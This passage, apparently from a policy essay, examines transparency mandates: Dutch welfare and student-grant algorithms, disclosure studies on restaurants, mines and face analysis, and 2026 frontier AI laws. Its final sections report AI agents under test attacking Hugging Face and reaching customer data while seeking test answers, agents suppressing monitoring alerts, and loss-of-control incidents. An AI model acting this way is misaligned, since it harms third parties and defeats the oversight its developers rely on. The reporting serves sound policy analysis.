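But according to the WIRED story, the city had already paused the model in 2021, after its audit office warned that some of the data could produce biased results and that residents could not tell whether the algorithm had flagged them. *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), published by the Pulitzer Center, a nonprofit that funds journalism, wrongly credits the 2023 investigation with forcing the suspension. The 2023 reporting may have made it harder to bring the model back.

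In *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, Feathers (2023) also overstates the harm by writing that Rotterdam used the algorithm to deny benefits to tens of thousands of people. With about 1,000 investigations a year, the algorithm could have flagged only a few thousand people, and many of them would have kept their benefits.

Pausing the model did not clearly make life easier for claimants. In December 2021 a Mrs Ceylan told a council committee that officials still stormed into people's homes in threes and turned everything upside down, including the laundry basket. Kersing's *The Digital Welfare State* quotes her statement, in which she also demanded that citizens get complete insight into their data. Rotterdam could investigate claimants without the model because it had always chosen some people for checks at random or by theme. Nobody has published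 a count of wrongful investigations before and after the pause.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to avoid these problems. It began designing Smart Check in 2019 to choose which new welfare applications investigators should examine. More than half of the city's investigations of applicants found no wrongdoing, and officials hoped to investigate fewer people while finding more real errors. They projected that the system would save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

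The model used 15 factors, such as an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. Its designers chose a type of algorithm that lets staff see how each factor contributes to a score. They trained it on about 3,400 past investigations, so it could also learn the habits of past investigators.

The city consulted its data protection officer, a privacy commission and the consultancy Deloitte, and all three approved. From autumn 2021 it also consulted the Participation Council, a group of 15 benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded officials to use fewer variables and to drop age. In March 2022 it asked them to abandon the project, arguing that the system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, but officials continued. This is a rare case in which the people affected got information before a system went live.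 They improved the design but had no power to stop the project.

#### The bias tests

In January 2023 Lighthouse Reports sent Amsterdam a records request and was surprised when the city complied immediately. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains that privacy law prevented the city from sharing applicants' records, so the reporters designed tests, and the city ran them and sent back totals for each group. The reporters had to trust the city to run the tests properly, and the city could not exactly reproduce some of its earlier results. But they got both the model and the outcomes, which nobody had managed in Florida or Rotterdam.

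In 2022 the first version of Smart Check had revived the dispute over COMPAS.

| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged by the model | 35% | 53% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of everyone in the group | 14% | 18% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those with nothing to investigate (false positive rate) | 26% | 44% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 40% | 33% |

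The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last, its flags were more often wrong for Dutch applicants. Amsterdam chose to equalise the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

Its data scientists did this by reweighting the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave applicants with a non-Western nationality less weight and those with a Western nationality more. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved it. The gap almost disappeared on the city's chosen measure, but the gap in the last row grew. The gap between parents and other applicants, which the city had not tested for, also grew.

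The city also tested its caseworkers, which governments rarely do. The caseworkers were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, a different bias from the model's.

#### The live pilot

In 2023 Amsterdam ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model. It flagged more people than caseworkers had but was hardly better at finding applications that deserved investigation. It was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, the reverse of its earlier bias. Women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged.

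Lighthouse's explanation for the extra flags is convincing. More than half of the training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people, so the cut-off was probably too low. The reversal is harder to explain, though some of it could be chance because there were so few applications.

In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. The project had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, according to the story republished by the Pulitzer Center. MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse and the newspaper Trouw did not publish that story until June 2025, so it did not end the project, but the prospect of scrutiny may have helped to. Groot Wassink later told the council that if the pilot had shown enormous bias, some parties "would have rightly criticized me about that". His remark is better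 evidence that openness makes officials more careful than most of what interviewees said about the registers, but Amsterdam was already unusually careful.

Caseworkers, who were also biased, went back to assessing applicants. The city promised a report on their biases but has postponed it several times. Women probably gained little from the change, since both the caseworkers and the piloted model tended to flag them wrongly.

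Smart Check's entry in the national register, Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, is misleading. It lists the system as out of use but still includes the claims that it treats groups more equally than the existing process and judges applications better than staff. Officials last edited the entry in September 2025, almost two years after the pilot contradicted both claims.

### Student-grant checks at DUO

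DUO, the Dutch agency that pays student grants, gives more money to students who live away from their parents. From 2012 to 2023 it used a simple points system to look for students who were pretending to have moved out. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (2025) reports that the system scored more than 350,000 students.

The points depended on a student's age, type of education and distance from the parental home. DUO staff chose whom to check from the resulting list. A contractor then visited the student's home or questioned the neighbours, and DUO decided whether to reclaim the grant and add a fine.

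One student, Amir, lived with an aunt and uncle. Investigators visited six times, always during working hours, and found nobody home. Two neighbours then said they had seen only a couple and a young child. On that basis, DUO reclaimed more than €2,000 and fined Amir €1,000, according to Erasmus Magazine's *DUO fraud investigators mostly catch students with migration background* (2023).

#### From a survey of lawyers to an apology

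The press investigation used information from lawyers and did not involve the algorithm. Reporters from the Higher Education Press Agency, the research platform Investico and the broadcaster NOS contacted 70 lawyers, 32 of whom shared information about 376 court cases. The student had a migration background in 367 of those cases, according to Erasmus Magazine's *Students with migrant background particularly affected in alleged DUO fraud cases* (2023).

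That figure is weak evidence about the algorithm. It covers only students who went to court with a lawyer who answered the survey, and it doesn't separate the effect of the points system from that of the staff, the contractor or the neighbours. The minister confirmed to the Tweede Kamer (2023), the lower house of parliament, that most of DUO's decisions survived objections and appeals, but a student who lost an appeal may still have been picked unfairly.

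The reporting worked because the minister acted on it. According to Dutch News' *Student finance body ignored signs of ethnic profiling* (2023), lawyers had raised possible ethnic profiling with DUO in cases from 2021 and 2022, and one student had filed a discrimination complaint. Those warnings changed nothing, but within days of the June 2023 stories, DUO stopped using risk profiles and began choosing students at random.

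The ministry then commissioned the accountants PwC to investigate, and DUO turned to Algorithm Audit, a Dutch nonprofit. DUO did not record students' ethnicity, so the auditors later combined its records with grouped figures on migration background from the national statistics office. The Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2024), a minister's letter to parliament, reports that the points system labelled students with a non-European migration background high risk twice as often as students of Dutch origin. Staff then selected them for home visits six times as often.

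People made the algorithm's bias considerably worse, though the auditors found no sign that individual officials had done this deliberately. Some of the added bias may have come from working instructions, such as a rule to skip student housing.

Publishing the points system would probably not have revealed much of this. Its three factors look harmless, and none is ethnicity. A reader would also need to know that students with a migration background tend to live closer to their parents, which Times Higher Education's *Compensation call after students with ‘non-Dutch’ names targeted* reports, citing the ministry's explanation. The reader would still not know how staff used the list.

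DUO could have discovered the problem itself, because it had checked random samples of students in 2014 and 2017. When analysts finally compared the points with the results of those checks, age and type of education did not predict abuse well enough to justify using them. Distance had some predictive value, but only for certain distances and for students in higher education.

#### The compensation

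In March 2024 the government acknowledged and apologised for indirect discrimination, meaning that an apparently neutral method had put some groups at an unjustified disadvantage. That November the minister decided to cancel every fine and repayment demand that resulted from the selection process between 2012 and June 2023. The decision covered about 10,000 students and would cost €47 million, plus €14 million for administration.

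A further letter, the Dutch Ministry of Education's *Studiefinanciering* (2026), added damages to the refunds. About 12,000 students who had a home visit but no penalty will each be offered €500. The 10,000 who were penalised can take €2,000 plus interest or ask for an individual assessment. Up to 4,000 more, whom DUO visited during trials between 2009 and 2012, have to come forward themselves. The ministry expects the damages scheme to run until 2030 and cost €80 million, about half of it for administration. With the refunds, the total is about €141 million.

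No other case here produced a remedy on this scale for the people an algorithm had scored. The minister expected courts to throw out the evidence from home visits, as one court did in October 2024, because discrimination had tainted the selection. There was no other evidence. The government accepted that some students who had cheated would also get money, so the remedy doesn't show that all 10,000 were innocent.

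Random checks have removed the bias in who gets selected, but they could still lead to many needless visits. The ministry has not ruled out a new risk-based system, but independent experts would have to test it first.

### How the outsiders got their information

None of the four investigations began with information published under a transparency mandate for algorithms. Three began with requests under general records laws. The request was enough in Florida, but reporters in Rotterdam also needed months of negotiation and an accidental disclosure, and those in Amsterdam relied on the city's willingness to run tests for them. The DUO story came from a survey of lawyers, and the auditors who confirmed it used data that the agency and the statistics office supplied.

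The Dutch register contributed little. When the DUO story appeared, a member of parliament asked in written questions why the register listed no student finance algorithms (Tweede Kamer, 2023). Smart Check had an entry, but Amsterdam submitted it in spring 2023, after Lighthouse had asked for the documents.

Like the famous lawsuits, these cases are a poor sample, and they make records requests look more effective than they usually are. Lighthouse sent 100-odd requests for its first investigation and obtained one complete model. It got the data to test that model through a city employee's mistake.

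## Before-and-after studies: disclosure laws in other fields

No study of SyRI, COMPAS, the registers or Local Law 144 compared what happened to people with and without disclosure. Economists have made that comparison for restaurants and mines, because officials had counted illnesses and injuries for years before disclosure began. Researchers have also tested face-analysis software before and after a public audit.

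A simple before-and-after comparison can mislead, because other things change at the same time. Economists look for a similar group that the law did not affect and subtract its change from the change in the affected group. For example, hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by 13.3% in Los Angeles County in 1998, the year restaurants there began displaying hygiene grades, and rose by 3.2% in the rest of California. The difference, 16.5 percentage points, is a first estimate of the grades' effect. It relies on the assumption that admissions in Los Angeles would have changed as they did in the rest of the state if there had been no grades, which is probably false.

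### Hygiene grades in Los Angeles

In November 1997 a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty restaurant kitchens. A month later the county voted to make restaurants post a grade card in the window. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the only change was showing customers the result.

*The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Jin and Leslie, 2003) found that restaurant hygiene grade cards raised inspection scores by about 5%. A restaurant's revenue did not respond to its score before the cards, but afterwards a restaurant with an A brought in about 5% more than one with a B. Hospital admissions for food-related illness fell by about 20%. The fall in admissions mattered most, because inspectors could have been giving higher scores to kitchens that were no cleaner.

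Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019), in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, at first accepted the 20% figure and wanted to build on it in a trial of restaurant grades around Seattle. When they gathered more years of data, they found that one of the largest salmonella outbreaks in California's history had hit the south of the state shortly before grading began there. The main cause seems to have been contaminated eggs from a single large ranch. Illness fell across Southern California as the outbreak ended, but not in Northern California, which had not had the outbreak. Including Northern California in the comparison therefore made the grades look effective.

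Orange County, next to Los Angeles, had no restaurant grades. Its salmonella rate still fell at least as much.

| Reported salmonella cases per 100,000 people | Los Angeles | Orange County |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 25.2 | 24.8 |
| 1995 | 23.6 | 25.5 |
| 1996 | 21.0 | 21.0 |
| 1997 | 20.0 | 20.3 |
| 1998 (grades begin in Los Angeles) | 16.1 | 12.0 |
| 1999 | 11.8 | 11.0 |

Ho and colleagues then ran Jin and Leslie's model on the rest of Southern California, as if those counties had introduced grades in 1998. They estimated that hospital admissions fell by 24% to 27%, the same range the model gave for Los Angeles in their data. When they instead compared Los Angeles with the rest of Southern California, they estimated that admissions fell by about 4% where posting the card was compulsory and rose by about 12% where it was optional, but neither change was statistically distinguishable from zero.

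Jin and Leslie had used other digestive disorders, such as ulcers, as a second comparison because restaurant hygiene should not affect them. Ho and colleagues also found that the model wrongly assumed these disorders and food-related illness followed the same trend outside Los Angeles, where one was falling and the other rising. Correcting this while keeping the rest of California as the comparison reduced the estimated effect of compulsory posting from 27% to 18%. When Ho and colleagues also counted campylobacter, another very common cause of food poisoning, the effect became indistinguishable from zero.

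In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness fell relative to the rest of California but accepted that the fall was not statistically significant relative to the rest of Southern California. They suggested that the grades might also have improved hygiene in neighbouring counties, which is possible if, for instance, a restaurant chain raised its standards everywhere. Ho and colleagues' account is more convincing, because such spillovers cannot explain why illness was already falling before 1998, and their own test found no significant sign of spillovers.

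The grades may still have worked. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that better-designed comparisons lack the statistical power to detect even quite large effects. The uncertainty around their 4% estimate runs from roughly a 21% fall to a 17% rise, which barely includes the original 20% fall.

The original study also supported mandates less strongly than many officials assumed. Some cities in the county began requiring restaurants to post grades months after others did, and Jin and Leslie found that hospital admissions fell by nearly the same amount whether posting was required or optional. They cautioned that restaurants where posting was optional may have expected it to be required soon. Nearly 30 jurisdictions around the world have since adopted grades, and someone cited the finding on illness in 61% of the policy debates that Ho and colleagues identified.

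Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so there is still reason to think that customers noticed the grades. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with Yelp and the city of San Francisco, also found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12%. A special alert for the worst restaurants reduced purchase intentions by a further 9%, and restaurants that received an alert were less likely to earn a second. *Full Disclosure*, by Fung, Graham and Weil, distinguishes between disclosure that has effects and disclosure that is effective. Hygiene grades have had effects, but nobody has shown convincingly that they are effective at preventing illness. This is a problem for the book, which treats the Los Angeles grades as a model of good disclosure.

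### Mine safety records

On 5 April 2010 a disaster at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia killed 29 miners. Senator Jay Rockefeller responded by adding a section on mines to the Dodd-Frank Act, a law mostly about the financial industry. Companies that file reports with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, now have to include their mines' safety violations, fines and deaths in those reports, as set out in the SEC's *Mine Safety Disclosure* (2011). US companies must file a separate notice within four business days if an inspector finds an imminent danger.

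The federal mine safety agency had been publishing companies' safety records on its website since 2000, though Rockefeller said that companies did not have to disclose them publicly. Few people visited the site, and it listed each mine separately, often under the name of a subsidiary. An investor who wanted a company's overall safety record had to find and combine the records of its mines.

The law offered an unusual test because it put information that was already public in front of different readers. Christensen, Floyd and colleagues (2017), in *The real effects of mandated information on social responsibility in financial reports*, compared mines whose owners report to the SEC with mines whose owners do not. Injuries, productivity and citations for safety violations all fell at the mines with SEC-reporting owners relative to the others.

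*The Real Effects of Mandatory Dissemination of Non-Financial Information through Financial Reports* (2016), an earlier version of the study, estimated the falls at 11% for citations and 13% for injuries. At the average injury rate for these mines, 13% is about two fewer serious injuries a year for every 1,000 full-time workers. Coal miners also produced 7.1% less per hour, which the researchers estimated would add labour costs worth about 0.9% of revenue. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* repeats an error in the working paper's abstract by giving 0.9% as the fall in productivity, and so greatly understates the productivity loss that accompanied the safety gains.

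This comparison is more convincing than the one in Los Angeles. Citations and injuries at the two groups of mines had followed similar trends for years before 2010. Both groups also responded similarly to a 2006 safety law that followed an earlier disaster and applied to every mine. Minor citations, which companies did not have to report, fell as well, which suggests that inspectors were not going easier on companies by recording severe violations as minor ones. The injury count included only deaths, permanent disabilities and injuries that kept someone off work for at least a week, which are hard to hide. However, the 2010 disaster was deadlier than those of 2006 and may have alarmed SEC-reporting companies more than others.

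Why companies responded is less clear. Christensen and colleagues point to investors. A company's share price fell by an average of 0.41% in the two days after it filed an imminent danger notice. Before the law, when such orders appeared only on the agency's website, share prices did not noticeably react. Mutual funds also reduced their holdings in quarters when a company filed one of these notices. But the average price drop was only weakly significant, and about three quarters of the companies never filed such a notice. *Setting Materiality Thresholds for ESG Disclosures* (Olsen and colleagues, 2020) found that markets did not react to the safety incidents that coal companies had to disclose in their regular reports.

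Another possibility is that the law changed what executives paid attention to. Senior managers have to certify their company's financial reports, so they now sign off on its safety record every quarter. Christensen and colleagues mention this too, and it may explain as much as the share price does.

The disclosure rule also worked alongside strict enforcement. Federal inspectors visit every underground mine at least four times a year, and they can impose fines or close a mine. *Workplace Safety and Worker Productivity* (2020) found that injuries at coal mines fell by 20% after inspectors issued a "flagrant" violation, which carried a fine of up to $220,000. Mines with flagrant violations probably have more to fix than the average mine, so the 20% and 13% figures are not directly comparable. Disclosure still did fairly well for a policy that required no new inspections. But it might have done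 little without the inspectors, who supplied the facts and gave investors a reason to worry about them.

### Face-analysis software

In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published a public audit, not required by any law, of software that guesses a person's sex from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, and found that all three made far more mistakes with darker-skinned women than with lighter-skinned men. They sent the companies the results in December 2017, without naming the products, and two months later published them with the names.

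*Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies. The table shows the gap, in percentage points, between each product's highest and lowest error rates across groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.4 | 16.7 |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 | 3.6 |
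| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4 |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5 |

The study's main weakness is its two missing results for 2017. Amazon's gap might have been 31 points all along, or it might have fallen from 60 without any audit, a larger drop in points than Microsoft's. So the study cannot use the mine study's method of subtracting one group's change from the other's.

Other evidence makes it likely that the audit caused at least some of the improvement. IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results, and the other two followed within about four months. IBM and Microsoft both mentioned the audit when announcing their updates. Naming several competitors at once probably helped, since none would want to be the last with a bad result.

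The companies could also have improved on this particular test without improving much elsewhere. On its own version of the test, IBM reported an error rate of about 3.5% for darker-skinned women, but it counted only the cases in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini measured 17%. Guessing someone's sex is also a different task from checking whether two photographs show the same person, and errors on the second task matter more to a wrongly accused suspect. A 2019 US government study tested 189 algorithms on that task and found that many produced false matches far more often for Asian and African American faces than for white ones.

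In June 2020 IBM stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition (Meyer, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*, 2020). Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to police until a federal law regulated it, and Amazon barred police from using its product for a year (EPIC, *Tech Companies Pull Back on Face Surveillance*, 2020). The protests after the killing of George Floyd explain the timing much better than a 2018 audit does. But a person familiar with IBM's decision traced it to more than two years of criticism over accuracy and racial profiling (The Nation Thailand, *IBM's decision to abandon facial recognition technology fueled by years of debate*, 2020). The audit was a prominent part of that criticism.

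### Would the same conditions hold for algorithms?

The restaurant, mine and face-analysis software cases all had a simple measure, an audience that could punish a bad result, and a company that could fix the fault. These conditions make a response more likely but don't guarantee a good one. Ho and colleagues cite research that found nursing home ratings led patients to better homes, but only to a "minimal" extent. They also cite a study that found report cards for heart surgery did more harm than good, because of how hospitals selected their patients.

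#### A simple measure

Entries in an algorithm register usually have no such measure. The equivalent of a hygiene grade would be a sentence such as "Last year this model flagged 1,000 households, and investigators found nothing wrong in 600 of them." Even that might not satisfy everyone. In a 2005 article from Stanford Graduate School of Business, Leslie warned that a standard grade works poorly when users want different things, and the watchdogs and officials Nieuwenhuizen interviewed about the Dutch registers wanted different things.

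Hiring audits come closer to restaurant grades and mine citations in that readers can compare impact ratios. The comparison still fails, because employers choose who produces the numbers. County inspectors grade restaurants and federal inspectors cite mines whether or not the owners agree, but an employer in New York hires its own auditor and can quietly withhold a bad report. The Transparency Policy Project notes some evidence that even public restaurant inspectors became more lenient over time, and an auditor who depends on the employer for business has a stronger reason to be lenient.

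#### An audience that can punish

Diners can easily eat somewhere else, but welfare claimants have no alternative and most job applicants have few. The mine study is more encouraging, because the miners benefited without having to read the reports themselves. Other people read them, or executives feared they would.

The equivalent readers for a register are ministers, councillors and judges. The mine study suggests putting a fraud model's error figures in a document these people already have to read, such as the annual budget, and making a senior official sign it. But investors lose money when a regulator closes a mine, whereas a minister may lose nothing when officials search an innocent claimant's home, and some voters may even approve of strict checks.

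Investors might care about a hiring audit, since a low impact ratio could lead to a discrimination lawsuit. But they would learn little about any one employer from an audit based on pooled data.

#### The ability to fix the fault

A restaurant can clean its kitchen and a mine can slow down its work, but most employers cannot repair hiring software they bought from someone else. They can only complain, switch products or stop using it. Buolamwini and Gebru avoided this problem by naming the companies that made the software they tested. A hiring law could do the same by requiring vendors to publish results from a common test, which would also let employers compare products before buying.

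A government agency usually has more control over its model, but it may not know how to make the model fair. The makers of face-analysis software could check each guess against a correct answer, and they reduced errors both for darker-skinned women and overall. A welfare office can check its model's predictions only for the people it investigates. Amsterdam tried to remove one bias from Smart Check and ended up with the opposite bias in the live pilot.

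## What the record predicts for transparency rules on frontier AI developers

Unlike an employer that has bought faulty hiring software, frontier developers (the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models) can fix the products they sell. Mines and restaurants can likewise fix their own safety problems. But the new laws mostly require developers to describe their own precautions, and no AI model yet receives anything like a restaurant's hygiene grade. The record of earlier mandates supports fairly specific predictions about these laws, and events since July 2026 already provide evidence on several of them.

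### The rules in December 2026

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in September 2025, a year after vetoing a stricter bill. It took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). Its main duties apply to frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report each time it releases a new frontier model. A risk is catastrophic if it could seriously injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage, according to The New Republic's *Risk Assessment*.

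Developers must send other information only to the state's Office of Emergency Services. This includes summaries of the risks from models they use internally and reports of critical safety incidents, which are due within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). The maximum penalty is $1 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, or 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the revenue threshold.

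A developer also breaks the law if it does not follow its own framework. This gives SB 53 more force than New York City's hiring law, which requires nothing of an employer with terrible audit results. But it also gives developers a reason to write vague frameworks, because the state will struggle to prove that a company broke a promise to do "appropriate testing". A promise that two outside teams will test every model for four weeks is easier to enforce.

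New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It follows California's law closely but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident, and it creates an oversight office within the state's financial regulator. Illinois has enacted a similar law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025. Developers must publish a summary of their training data and keep technical documents ready for the European Commission's AI Office. Developers of models with "systemic risk", a category that normally begins at 10²⁵ calculations in training, must also test for serious dangers, reduce them and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply. Signatories write a safety framework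 and a report on each model, but the full versions go to the AI Office and the public gets summaries at most. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers. It can also order them to restrict or withdraw a model, which California's officials cannot do under SB 53.

The White House accord is the loosest of the four. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic signed it in September 2026. On 3 December they agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. They also promised minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by the same date. The announced terms do not include publishing the auditors' findings.

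The accord is nonbinding (Semafor, quoted in Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026) and has no penalty for a missed deadline (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). But the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission co-leads the task force that oversees it (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The commission can treat a company's broken promise to the public as deception, so the accord may have some indirect force.

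| Rule | Who discloses | What they disclose | Who receives it | Who checks | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Mainly frontier developers with revenue above $500 million | Framework and model reports; incidents and internal risk summaries | The public; the Office of Emergency Services | State officials; the attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Large frontier developers | Framework; incidents | The public; a new state office | The new office; the attorney general can sue | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
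| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models | Training-data summary; technical documents and serious incidents | The public; the AI Office and businesses that build on the model | The AI Office | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| White House accord | Six companies | Whatever the auditor needs to monitor safety | The auditor and a board committee | An auditor the company hires | None |

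### What the first year produced

In July 2026 about 700 AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. The attack lasted roughly two and a half days, according to a lawsuit described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Hugging Face said the agents had reached five customer datasets, apparently while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

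The hack, which OpenAI announced voluntarily on 21 July, was the sort of event people had in mind when they asked for a frontier AI law, but California said it did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho (2026) in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*. Under the law, a developer that loses control of a model generally has to report it only if someone dies or is injured.

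The state learned much more once it investigated. Attorney General Rob Bonta opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena at the end of that month and sued in November. According to the complaint, OpenAI told investigators about more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27.

That comparison is tentative because no court has tested the allegations, and OpenAI may have published the serious incidents and left out trivial ones. Its spokesperson told Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" since the hack, including detailed technical and independent reports. He also said that the suit seemed to single out OpenAI for a problem that every major lab has identified. Still, a gap of more than 50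 incidents is large, and outsiders could not have known about it before the investigation.

Bonta's suit relies on California's Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance law, both much older than SB 53. The Unfair Competition Law allows a penalty of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents once against each of the two OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, a trivial sum for the company. Bonta also wants the court to order OpenAI to change how it works and surrender profits from the alleged violations. Those orders would affect the company far more.

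There is less evidence on routine compliance. Ten months after the law took effect, *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and colleagues, listed basic questions California still had to settle, including which companies the law should cover and how detailed a framework should be. Until it does, outsiders can check that a framework exists but can't easily judge whether it is good enough. The number of incident reports companies have filed is also not yet public. From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must publish a yearly summary without company names.

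The best measure of openness from before SB 53 is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores developers on 100 indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The drop in the average overstates the change in openness, because the researchers made several indicators stricter and scored some companies for the first time (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM's score suggests that a company can disclose a great deal and stay in business, but IBM does not build the most capable models, so it has fewer alarming results to disclose.

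The index came out in December 2025, which makes it a useful baseline. The first edition to cover a full year of SB 53 could show whether the law made companies more open, but not whether their models are safer.

The new rules may have their greatest effect outside public disclosure. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026), which assesses 13 organisations, found uneven progress in public reporting and warned that recent laws and voluntary commitments increasingly move information out of public view. California's incident reports and Europe's model reports fit that description.

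### Five predictions

The percentages below are rough judgments of how likely each prediction is to hold through the end of 2027.

#### Few incidents will appear in official counts (85%)

New York employers could decide for themselves whether the hiring law covered them, and few published anything. Frontier developers will find that harder, because revenue and computing power are much easier to measure than whether a tool "substantially" assists a decision, and the companies are already well known. Nearly all of them will probably publish a framework.

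Developers have discretion in how they classify incidents. Suppose an agent copies a file of passwords during a test and an engineer shuts it down an hour later. Nobody is hurt, so the company may decide it has nothing to report. It may be right about the law, so a very low official count could be consistent with full compliance. This would be null compliance again, because outsiders could not tell whether a company had no incidents or had classified them as not reportable.

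#### Published safety reports will leave out important results (80%)

Organisations that wrote their own disclosures tended to leave out the numbers that mattered most, such as the error rate of New York's child welfare model. An AI developer could similarly report that it tested a model's ability to break into computers and judged the safeguards sufficient, without saying that the model got past those safeguards in 30 of 200 attempts.

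SB 53 prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, which should discourage outright lies. But a developer is much harder to punish for leaving out the 30 attempts than for claiming there were none, so the law will probably deter omissions less. If the complaint is accurate, OpenAI disclosed 27 incidents publicly but admitted more than 80 to investigators, which would fit this prediction.

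The accord's auditors might fill some of the gaps, since they should see internal records. But each company will choose and pay its own auditor. Some New York employers kept their bias audits private, and no rule in the accord would stop an AI company from doing the same.

#### Hardly anyone in the general public will read the documents (95%)

Job applicants could have used a hiring audit to decide where to apply. Someone choosing a chatbot has less reason to read a safety framework, because switching to another chatbot gives them almost no protection. If an AI system helps someone shut down a power grid, the blackout also affects customers of other AI companies and people who have never used AI.

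Laws that depend on ordinary users reading a technical document will achieve less than hoped. SB 53 does not really depend on those users, so it probably doesn't matter much whether they read the disclosures. Miners didn't have to read their employers' safety disclosures to benefit from them.

#### Regulators, litigants and specialists will use them (85%)

Lawyers and statisticians made use of Idaho's disability formula, and something similar has begun with what AI companies publish. Boone reports that Bonta's complaint draws on OpenAI's own publications, including a report that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and a research finding that more capable models are harder to supervise.

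A published framework is useful to a prosecutor mainly as a record of what the company promised. The state doesn't need to prove that a model was dangerous if it can show that the company didn't do what it promised.

Heavy use of disclosures by litigants makes omissions more likely, unless the law requires the specific figures that companies would prefer to withhold. OpenAI published a candid research result, and within weeks it appeared in a lawsuit against the company. Lawyers at other developers will have noticed, and some probably already advise their clients to publish less, as New York lawyers may have done with bad bias audits.

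#### Disclosure alone will not end risky practices (65%)

Dutch agencies kept profiling poor neighbourhoods after the SyRI ruling, and Wisconsin judges continued to use COMPAS despite the written warning. An AI company could similarly announce that a model had failed a safety test and shelve it, then train a successor on nearly the same data and release it under a new name.

There is already some evidence against this prediction. According to Quiroz-Gutierrez, OpenAI announced in August 2026 that a forthcoming model, Astra, had reached a critical threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work on the model until it had stronger security controls. Nobody had ordered the pause, but OpenAI announced it only a month after the Hugging Face hack, when regulators, customers and reporters were watching the company. It is therefore weak evidence of what a developer would do in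 a year without such an incident.

Europe will probably be the exception, because the Commission can order a model off the market. If it does so even once, other developers will have a stronger reason to act on their own bad results before publishing them.

### Where the comparison is weak

#### A few famous companies

Six companies signed the accord, whereas New York's hiring law may cover thousands of employers. A small office could therefore read every framework, and journalists already write about each major model release. The state can also hire people who understand the documents. One researcher who worked on *Trust but Verify* has since moved to California's Office of Emergency Services, though two others credited on it went to Anthropic and OpenAI. New York City's department, by contrast, told the city council that it had no expertise in AI.

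These advantages should raise compliance with simple duties such as publishing a framework, but they help much less with getting companies to report incidents that only their own staff have seen.

#### Catastrophes instead of individual mistakes

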